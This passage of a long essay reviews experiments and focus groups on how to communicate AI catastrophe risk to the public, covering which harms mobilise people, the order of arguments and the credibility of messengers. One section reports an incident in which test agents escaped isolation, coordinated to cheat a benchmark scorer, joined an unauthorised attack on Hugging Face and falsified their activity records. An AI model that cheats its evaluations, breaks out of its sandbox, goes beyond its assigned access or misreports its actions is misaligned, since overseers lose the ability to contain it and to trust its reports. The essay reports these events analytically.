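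The trial was large enough to detect the first difference but not the second. The Lab had planned eight groups in each country, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers and charities seek grants. If it kept to that number, each group had about 433 people. With a quarter of them signing, the difference between two groups has a 95 percent margin of error of about six percentage points.

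The petition is the strongest part of the design because signing is an action and not a promise, but the post gives only the overall signing rate. If a quarter of people signed in every group, the choice of harm made no difference to signing, and the index must reflect what people said they would do. Many may also have been ready to sign before they read anything, since the same post reports that 89 percent of Britons want an independent AI regulator. Separate signing rates for each group, including one that read about no harm, would show how many signatures each text produced.

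The post also lists what moved people from concern to action: anger, a sense that the harm is arriving now, and concern for others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but it may not have caused it. People who already distrust technology companies are likely to be both angrier and more willing to sign. The Lab had also expected anger to matter. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it named anger first among five ingredients of a successful movement.

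Better support comes from a preregistered study outside AI, on emotions and politics, in which Stantcheva, Algan and colleagues (2025) found that anger influenced people's policy views much more than fear did. The study measured views, not actions, but it suggests one reason extinction messages might struggle, since they are usually meant to frighten people. Stressing who is taking the risk, and that nobody else agreed to it, might make people angrier. The Lab could test this cheaply by giving two groups the same extinction argument, with a machine as the culprit in one version and a company in the other.

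Environmental harm came first, and the Lab has connections to climate activism. According to the Manifund proposal, the Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Preregistration doesn't ensure that the researchers wrote every text equally well. Readers would need to compare the environmental and extinction texts to judge that.

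Two other accounts from early 2026 describe Lab research in which a different harm came first. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and inferred that it was the most likely to prompt protest. It is unclear from either account whether this was the same trial. If it was, the harm that worried people most was not the one they were most willing to act on, and the Network was wrong to infer protest from concern.

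### Why jobs came first in only one study

Part of the explanation is that Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test any environmental messages. If the environment is left out of the four British scores in the post, jobs come first and extinction comes last. The Lab's score of 38 for relationship harms doesn't contradict the success of the messages about children in the American study, because relationship harms aren't the same as harm to children. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest.

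Environmental messages might well have beaten jobs in America too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Gallup poll from May 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. It also counts more than 800 local groups organising against them, many over water and electricity bills.

The studies also measured different responses. A person can find a message about job loss very compelling without knowing what to do about it. In focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. British attitudes may add to this. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects, but they are somewhat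 less concerned about their own jobs.

It's easier to see what to do about a data centre, because it has a site, a planning application and neighbours. In October 2026 Pownall petitioned the British government to consult the public about AI's effects on water, energy, wildlife and land (*Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*). The petition passed 10,000 signatures within three days and later reached 28,882. That fits the trial's result, but a single petition can't show that the subject attracts more signatures than job loss or extinction would.

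The forum post makes a bolder comparison. About 300 people attended a London protest in February 2026 that involved PauseAI, a group campaigning on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march. Turnout at the march also doesn't measure the appeal of the extinction message alone. Transformer reported that a second group, Pull the Plug, helped organise it, speakers covered a range of harms, and marchers often brought up data centres and water.

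The order of jobs and the environment in the results may also depend on how many people the sample contained from two politically active groups. The Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries identified a group it called World Guardians, who sign petitions, worry about climate change more than average and don't feel their own jobs are especially vulnerable. They would raise the score of environmental harms on any index of willingness to act. Another group, Tech-Positive Urbanites, joins protests much more often than average and is acutely worried about its own jobs, so having more of them in a sample could raise the score of job losses.

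The format may also have affected the ranking. American respondents saw messages side by side, so they always judged extinction against another message, often about a harm that felt closer to home. The Lab's proposal described split samples, in which different people read about different harms. If the British trial worked that way, respondents decided whether to act without comparing extinction with job loss. That is the more realistic test, because newcomers usually hear one message at a time. Extinction came last in both formats, so the comparison itself is less likely to have caused the result.

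### Changing minds and getting signatures

Surveys of concern gave no reason to expect extinction to do so much worse than jobs in these rankings. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people, 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls around 60 percent were also concerned about losing control of AI.

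Experiments on other causes suggest why people's concern about an issue is a poor guide to whether they will act on it. For *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults to talk with AI systems. Each system tried to persuade its partner to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. A control group talked to an AI about something unpolitical. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

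The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. But the versions that most increased support for a petition weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five AI models with three types of conversation, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

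These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few versions. The first is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. So the experiments found no sign of a relationship but can't rule out a moderate one.

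In both experiments, some of the AI systems had instructions to give people as much information about the issue as possible. In the first, these conversations increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other conversations, but had almost the same effect on signing (12 points compared with 13). In the second, giving information was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. Asking people to plan when and how they would act got more signatures, and a mixture of all the strategies got the most.

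Versions that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. The corresponding correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15. An introduction to AI risk that teaches newcomers a lot may therefore make them more worried without producing more signatures than a less informative one.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion and mobilisation work on different people. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, and produced signatures mainly among people who already had. This finding was exploratory, but it would explain the weak correlation. Suppose two groups of 100 people each hear a different message about regulating AI. In each group, 60 people already support regulation, and five of them would sign a petition anyway. Message A wins over ten opponents,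 none of whom sign. Message B changes nobody's mind but gets ten more supporters to sign. Message A would do better in a survey of attitudes, with 70 supporters to B's 60, but B would produce 15 signatures to A's five.

Concern may still matter, because most of the people who signed already cared, and something must have made them care. A newcomer to the extinction argument who already wants AI regulated for other reasons may need only a petition and some encouragement to sign it. Someone who has never thought about AI probably needs a reason to care first, and information seems to provide one effectively. The right measure depends on which kind of newcomer a speaker is addressing.

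The experiments compared ways of persuading people about the same petitions, so they don't directly show that different harms would produce the same mismatch. None of the petitions was about AI catastrophe. Participants were also paid, and signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a campaign. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a rise in concern, like the one Hoes and Gilardi found among readers of extinction headlines, as a sign that people are about to act.

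### Making a distant risk personal

Messages about jobs and children may do well partly because people can picture the harm in their own lives. A speaker could try to make a less familiar risk as easy to picture by describing what it would do to the listener. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The As-If Machine*, using two preregistered experiments on cuts to American science funding and a cyberattack on satellites.

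Participants first answered questions about their circumstances. An AI system then wrote the opening of a story in which the event affected them personally, and suggested phrases as they continued it. In the funding experiment, for instance, the participant needed a specialist but faced a 14-month wait because of cuts to medical training. Participants spent about six minutes writing. One comparison group read a story by an expert on the same general subject, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

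The table shows how much writing a personal story increased psychological closeness (how close the risk felt to people's own lives) and support for policies to deal with the risk. The effects are in standard deviations. An effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a story was more supportive than about 71 percent of the comparison group.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cyberattack (894 people) |
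|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, against the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | +0.10 (could be chance) | +0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but only the one about satellites changed policy views much. So making a risk feel close isn't enough to change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also replaced the two policy questions in one experiment with seven more sensitive questions in the next, which could account for some of the difference.

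The ready-made stories had surprisingly little effect. Subtracting one comparison from the other implies that the expert's story raised policy support by only about 0.13 standard deviations over unrelated writing in the satellite experiment, and lowered it by 0.06 in the funding experiment. Both differences could be due to chance. The funding experiment didn't compare the expert and personal stories fairly, because its expert story was about a girl whom a new therapy cured of cancer, not about the effects of cuts. But the satellite story described the everyday consequences of an attack, and the personal version still had a much larger effect. Vivid detail may matter less than whether the story is about the reader.

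Newcomers seem to respond more strongly. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised policy support by 0.32 standard deviations over the expert's story and by 0.21 over unrelated writing. Among better-informed people, it had almost no effect on support. In the satellite experiment, the estimates were again larger for people less familiar with the topic, though the difference was clear only compared with unrelated writing.

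Like the satellite attack, an AI catastrophe is technical, and few people have experienced anything like it. But extinction is harder to turn into a personal story, because it is easier to describe a day without navigation or phone payments than a world with no people in it. A story about an earlier stage might work better, such as one about a hospital or bank whose AI systems no longer follow their operators' instructions. That loss of control is part of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

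Even if such a story worked, it might not mobilise anyone. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to oppose cuts to satellite security was 0.41 standard deviations higher than with the expert's story, but nobody had to act on it. A personal story can also make an unlikely event feel as close as a likely one. Participants wanted more money spent on satellite security after writing about an attack, although writing gave them no evidence of how likely one was.

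## Present harms first, catastrophe second: the 2026 focus groups

Extinction came last in the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, but a speaker can begin with harms that people already worry about, such as job losses, and then move on to catastrophe. In the summer of 2026 Engagious, a company that tests persuasive messages for clients, tried a script in this order on conservatives and liberals. By the second round of tests, both groups found the catastrophic part plausible. However, Engagious had rewritten the script between rounds, and the rewriting probably explains more of the improvement than the order does.

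### Why present harms might open the way

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) explains the order. The researchers expected that they would first have to address people's current concerns about AI, and that this would give them the credibility to introduce catastrophic risks and turn to regulation.

The final script opens with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and dehumanisation. It moves on to an emerging problem, an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems. It then describes future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI threatens humans by itself. The script closes with six policies. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch", and the government would tighten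 export controls on AI chips. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centres.

Engagious's reasoning depends on trust. A listener who dislikes the local data centre hears a speaker share that concern, decides the speaker is sensible, and is more willing to consider the next, stranger claim. Concern about one AI problem might also add to concern about others without any change in trust. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this usually happens, and cites the Zurich experiments in support. But if worries reinforce each other, hearing about extinction could make job losses seem more serious just as easily as the reverse, so this effect gives no reason to put either first.

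A commenter on the forum post *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* recommends starting instead with things the average person accepts about speed, memory and strategic planning. He would argue from these only that AI risk is worth taking seriously, and leave how soon and how large the risk is for later. He says an argument's premises should be more plausible than its conclusion, and that many people stop listening at the mention of nanotechnology or an AI that rapidly improves itself.

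Present harms give little logical support to the argument that AI could escape human control. The fact that AI may take someone's job supports it only by showing that AI is becoming capable. Someone could agree with everything said about a data centre's water use and be no closer to accepting that AI could escape human control. If opening with present harms helps, it probably helps more through trust or mood than through logic.

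Starting with present harms could also backfire. People who came to hear about jobs may feel tricked when the subject changes to extinction, or find extinction more far-fetched after something so ordinary. Those who leave early won't hear about extinction at all. And people who join a campaign because of data centres may go on caring only about data centres.

### Three company heads and a break-in

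Engagious held its first round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and its second on 13 and 20 August. Both rounds included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In Round 1, the catastrophe argument relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Conservatives don't seem to be less worried about AI in general. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Conservatives may have distrusted these three messengers. But YouGov had found them less concerned than liberals about AI ending humanity, so they may also have doubted this claim whoever made it.

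Between the rounds, more details emerged about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the three company heads in the script with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect," saying that risks people had regarded as conjecture and scaremongering now seemed real to them.

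The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that OpenAI had been testing agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave one another messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Many aimed to trick the program that scored the exercises. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a short summary with the same title that the agents had a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours.

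The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also learned to falsify parts of their activity records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

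METR published its report on 26 August, six days after the last focus group, so Engagious must have relied on earlier accounts. The script described an OpenAI model escaping its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacking others and engaging in deception. METR's findings broadly support this description. However, wherever METR saw agents reason about falsifying records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and not people, which might have mattered to the participants.

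The incident is good evidence for part of the catastrophe argument because it shows that AI agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended, cooperate without permission and attack a real company to achieve that goal. It is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat humanity, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. Participants who became more worried after hearing about it were responding at least partly to new evidence, rather than to the order of the arguments.

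### Several changes at once

The break-in wasn't the only thing that Engagious changed:

| Part of the test | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for fearing catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Effect of AI on people | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
| Science fiction | No open acknowledgement | Open acknowledgement that the risk sounds like Hollywood |
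| Reaction to the catastrophic claim | Fairly convincing to liberals, unconvincing to conservatives | Plausible to both |

Each change might have helped. Participants hadn't found the claim about people getting dumber very compelling, because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. The replacement scored much better, and people may more readily believe what a script says about the future if it describes their own lives accurately. The open reference to science fiction may have answered an objection that participants were already forming, and several of them later brought up films themselves.

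Removing the company heads could have helped even if nothing had replaced them, particularly among conservatives. The break-in was also a better story than a list of warnings. A test reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* suggests that people become more concerned when they can easily imagine the danger. The post contrasts an AI asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell with AIs that earn money and rent more computers until there are billions of them. If vividness made the difference, an equally detailed fictional story might have worked as well as a true one. Engagious thinks the incident worked because it was real, but no group heard a fictional version.

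Engagious's summary also gives neither group sizes nor dial scores. If each of the four kinds of participant had one group of ten people per round, which would be normal for focus groups, each round would have 40 people. A comparison of the two rounds would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a message. Smaller differences would be harder to detect. The evidence is weaker still if members of a group influenced one another.

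Engagious has run its dial tests online since 2020, so one group can include people from different regions instead of ten people from the same town. But it promises clients that their message will work, which gives it a commercial reason to find one that does. For comparison, the groups also heard an opposing script about AI's benefits, and they didn't believe many of its claims about health, food production, the economy or AI as an "infinitely patient tutor". Engagious calls the script's arguments weak. A script by someone who believed in those benefits would have been a harder test.

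### Did the order help?

Engagious had no group that heard about catastrophe first, so it could not show that present harms should come first. Everyone in Round 2 who became worried about catastrophe might have become just as worried if they had heard the topics in reverse order, or had heard nothing about jobs and data centres.

Round 1 is mild evidence against relying on the order of the arguments. Before the research began, Engagious had decided to start with present harms, so the first script presumably did so, and it still failed to convince conservatives about catastrophe. The opening may have made them less dismissive, but whatever credibility it earned wasn't enough to persuade them of a claim they thought was poorly supported. Engagious says it hadn't foreseen the need for a real example.

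Participants also supported all six policies in Round 1 whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who only want mandatory testing may not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone. Campaigners for a long halt to AI development might need to, because a halt would cost far more and present harms may not seem to justify it. Engagious didn't test such a policy.

The script's description of regulation also seems to have mattered. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals also liked the measures, but some expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men objected that American rules wouldn't bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These objections don't depend on whether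 catastrophe is plausible, so a speaker who had persuaded people of the danger would still have to answer them.

### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have randomised the order of extinction and present-harm messages. Pew Research Center (2025) randomised the order of two questions about spotting AI-generated pictures, video and text, and recorded that order in its data. An order effect between those questions would reveal little about how people respond to arguments about AI catastrophe.

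Other experiments use suitable materials but present them in a fixed order, or vary only the content. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a preregistered experiment on health information, some participants read cards explaining how language models work and then cards about the resulting risks. The explanations always came first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have worked as well afterwards. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares people's views before and after they read a packet of articles. The researchers included one packet, labelled "Doomsday", about severe, large-scale risks to society, to check that a single reading session could shift opinion detectably. Each participant read only one packet, so the experiment can't show whether the order of packets matters.

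YouGov's *How does question order impact survey responses?* reports a randomised experiment on a different subject that gives some idea of what to expect. Americans were randomly assigned to rate either their own political party or the opposing party first. Those who rated the opposing party first scored their own party about half a scale point lower than those who rated their own party first. YouGov checked how much this result varied by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the same answers. Across these samples, the people who began with the opposing party never gave their own party the higher average.

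The effect didn't work in reverse. People rated the opposing party slightly higher if they had already rated their own, but the difference appeared in only about 80 percent of the new samples, so it could easily be chance. So starting with job losses might change how people judge extinction even if starting with extinction doesn't change how they judge job losses. But YouGov's participants only answered questions, whereas a persuasive message gives people new information as well as a new point of comparison.

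### An experiment on order

The missing experiment would need at least four groups of newcomers. The first would read about present harms and then extinction, and the second would read the same two texts in the opposite order. The third would read about lighthouses and then extinction, and the fourth would read two texts unrelated to AI. The comparison with the third group would use a method called priming. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes this method, in which some people encounter one subject before answering questions about another and a control group doesn't.

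Everyone would rate how plausible they find the claim that AI could cause human extinction, once after the first text and again after the second. With invented results on a scale from 1 to 7, the experiment might look like this:

| Texts, in order | After the first text | After the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms, extinction | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Extinction, present harms | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Lighthouses, extinction | 3.2 | 3.8 |
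| Lighthouses, gardening | 3.2 | 3.2 |

In this example, people who read about present harms before the extinction text end up at 4.1, compared with 3.8 for those who read about lighthouses first. Present harms help just as much when they come after the extinction text, so the order doesn't change the final result. A speaker whose audience will stay to the end could use either order. A speaker who expects many people to leave halfway would do better to start with extinction, since those people would leave at 3.8 instead of 3.4. An experiment that measured opinion only at the end would not detect this difference.

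Asking questions between the two texts could itself affect the results. In the homeopathy experiments, order mattered when people gave a rating between the texts and made no detectable difference when they didn't. Researchers could randomly assign half of each group to skip the middle questions, since most real audiences aren't asked any. They should also let people stop reading whenever they like and record who stops. If sceptics quit because of the extinction text, comparing only those who finished would make the extinction-first order look better than it is.

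Studies of argument order should measure trust as well as belief, because an order could raise one and lower the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* separates people's overall trust in language models from their preference for using one over an alternative, and from their confidence in judging when to rely on one. Researchers testing AI warnings could similarly ask participants whether the messenger seems honest, whether the messenger seems to know the subject, and whether they would listen to that person again. They could also ask whether the text was about what participants had expected, which would show whether people feel tricked by a change of subject.

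Measuring trust after each text would also test Engagious's explanation. If opening with present harms works by earning credibility, trust in the messenger should rise after the text on those harms. A stronger test would attribute the second text to a different person for half the participants. The benefit should shrink for that group if it depends on trust in the first speaker, but not if worry simply spreads from one subject to the next.

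Policy support would be a poor main outcome because it is already high. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a vast majority of Americans already want AI companies to have to meet independent safety benchmarks. If 85 percent of people support a rule before they read anything, no message can add more than 15 points, and two orders that differ in persuasiveness may produce almost the same result. Researchers could instead ask about policies with greater trade-offs or give participants a real petition to sign.

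An order effect is likely to be small because both groups read the same material. The Zurich extinction headlines raised ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If those ratings varied about as much as answers in Field's survey of AI professionals, the increase was 0.2 standard deviations. In the search-page experiment by Xu and colleagues, moving a summary to the top made the effect of seeing it 40 to 65 percent larger. An order effect in the same proportion would be roughly 0.08 to 0.14 standard deviations, so 0.1 is a reasonable size to plan for.

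The number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

| True difference (standard deviations) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 63 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people. A study the size of Wilson's, with 25 readers per text, would have almost no chance of detecting the effect of swapping two texts. The 1,570 people in each group must also all be newcomers for the result to apply to newcomers. If half of each group skipped the middle questions, the final comparison would keep its full sample, but the comparison after the first text would have only 785 people per group and could reliably detect only differences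 of about 0.14 or more.

Asking people for their opinion beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed. If those answers correlated at 0.7 with the final ones, adjusting for them would cut the sample by about half, to 800 per group. But asking about extinction just before the first text would introduce the subject to people who were supposed to hear about present harms first, so the researchers would have to ask days earlier, among questions on other subjects.

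Four groups of 1,570 make 6,280 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies. Wilson paid 80 people a total of $125.71, or $1.57 each, to take a three-minute survey. At that rate per minute, a ten-minute experiment with 6,280 people would cost about $33,000. At no extra cost, the researchers could also randomise whether the extinction text, which three of the four groups would read, relies on the Hugging Face break-in or on warnings from company heads. Comparing the two versions would indicate how much that change alone could have contributed to the improvement in Engagious's Round 2.

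## Who gives the warning: scientists, company heads and campaigners

Engagious's focus groups couldn't show whether conservatives distrusted the company heads quoted in the first script, because too much else changed between rounds. Few experiments have varied only the messenger. In the most informative one, on AI's energy use, the messenger made almost no difference.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

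Psychologists divide a source's credibility into expertise (whether the source is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the source would tell it). Persuasion depends on how the audience judges both.

Company heads who warn about AI have unusual expertise, because their companies work with models that nobody outside has seen, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster progress, critics conclude that it is either hypocritical or using fear as marketing. A commentary in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, compared the situation to Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun "are asking to be trusted".

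University scientists usually know less about unreleased models than company heads do, but they have no product to sell. Campaigners don't sell AI either, but some have books to promote, and an audience may expect them to find danger wherever they look.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can double as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone would have to be extremely powerful and investors want to own powerful technology. Richard Seymour made the case from the left in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He interpreted industry insiders' warnings as claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Company heads also accuse one another of this. In spring 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic repeated his fear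 of a "serious employment crisis" just after his company had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

The usual reply is that people seldom lie against their own interests, so a warning that hurts the speaker's business is probably sincere. The strength of this argument depends on whether the warning hurts the business. Suppose a listener thinks that 10 out of 100 company heads privately fear catastrophe, and that 6 of those 10 would say so in public. If warnings are bad for business, perhaps only 9 of the other 90 would give the same warning. Hearing a company head give it then raises the listener's estimate that the speaker is afraid from 10 percent to 6 ÷ 15, or 40 percent. If warnings are good for business and 45 of the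 other 90 would give one, the estimate rises only to 6 ÷ 51, or about 12 percent.

There is some evidence that warnings hurt AI companies. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, March 2026) cited a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and reported that several company heads privately feared a movement to ban it. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played down the risk of extinction, although they too would gain if investors thought AI was enormously powerful. Concern about extinction is also older than the companies. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it goes back decades, and called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" (openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that company heads might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

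Some company heads who warn about AI probably have mixed motives. They can be sincerely afraid and also notice that the fear attracts investors. A young company that has to raise billions gains more from a story about enormous power than Meta does, since Meta can pay for its AI out of advertising. Sincerity is a reason to trust a company head's motives, but a sincere one may still be wrong about the danger.

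Distrust of the messenger can also lead people to overlook evidence from other sources. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) accused the companies of "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. He listed loss of control among the dangers that had never happened. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than three months before he wrote the piece in October, and outside investigators had confirmed it.

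### Leaving the company first

An insider who resigns can weaken the suspicion that the warning is marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risk (Fortune, 2026). When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to his post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger publicly supported him while still working at Anthropic, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

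People kept arguing about Coxon's credibility after he resigned. Some critics called him an entry-level employee, and others called him a Democratic operative. Marcus, who thinks Coxon's prediction is wrong, defended him against both charges, pointing out that Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believe, but he considered some of Coxon's other claims outside Coxon's expertise.

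In another Fortune (2026) article, journalist Taylor Lorenz objected that Coxon gave no specific examples of negligence, and fellow journalist Ian Krietzberg objected that Coxon revealed nothing the public didn't already know. An insider's main advantage over a professor is access to private information. If an insider doesn't disclose any, the audience has to take the insider's expertise on trust.

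Resigning doesn't guarantee attention either. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". His announcement received about 1 million views in 48 hours, and Coxon's received over 110 million. Both men were departing Anthropic researchers, so Coxon's larger audience probably had more to do with his blunter claim, Hubinger's support and the summer's news about rogue agents.

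### Whom people say they trust

Surveys suggest that independent scientists would be the best messengers. They were the most trusted group in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), which also found that people did not trust company heads. In Rainey Center's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, voters said by 54 to 15 percent that the heads of technology companies should stay out of politics. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on extinction risk, asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists did well, but one person in five trusted nobody.

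Scientists who work on AI may not benefit fully from this trust. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they doubted their prudence, though opinions of AI scientists were less divided along political lines. A newcomer may not distinguish an AI professor who warns about the technology from the people building it.

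These surveys record whom people say they trust, which isn't the same as who changes their minds.

### The same claim from a scientist or a journalist

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this in a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups of about 430. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Two other groups read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. For each claim, one group's text cited a scientist or scientific study and the other's cited a news article. The control group read nothing.

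The table shows how far each text moved answers from the control group's average. All the scales run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Control average | Positive, scientist | Positive, journalist | Negative, scientist | Negative, journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | 32.8 | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
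| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Preference for an ordinary fridge over one with AI | 36.1 | −16.8 | −7.7 | +4.2 | +4.1 |

The content of the message had a large effect on beliefs about the environment, and the messenger had almost none. The only clear difference between messengers was that the positive text made people keener on an AI fridge when it cited scientists. But Brodeur and colleagues made 28 comparisons, covering 14 outcomes for each of two kinds of message, and one or two differences that clear would be expected by chance. A sentence in their discussion stating that the messenger did have an impact contradicts their results and abstract, and is probably missing a "not".

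The experiment doesn't rule out a modest messenger effect. Judging by the published standard errors, the comparison between scientist and journalist has a margin of error of about seven points for beliefs about the environment and about six for support for regulation. The negative text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 points when it cited the news. That gap could be due to chance or to a real advantage for scientists.

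The messenger mattered little, even though people trusted the two sources very differently. Before the experiment, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47. The messenger may have had little effect because it appeared only in a few words and a link in otherwise nearly identical texts. The journalists were also passing on scientists' findings, so readers could have credited the scientists in both cases. However, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating that varied messengers' knowledge and trustworthiness and also found that only the content mattered.

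The result is weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe. The texts on energy gave specific figures that few readers had reason to doubt. Nobody can measure extinction risk in a comparable way, so a newcomer may have to rely more on the person making the claim. More importantly, neither messenger sold AI, and the suspicion of marketing concerns people with a financial interest. A text on electricity use attributed to the head of a company that builds data centres would have come closer to testing that suspicion.

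Brodeur and colleagues also planned to check whether people who trust scientists or the news respond differently to the texts, but left this for future work. They reported no results by political party.

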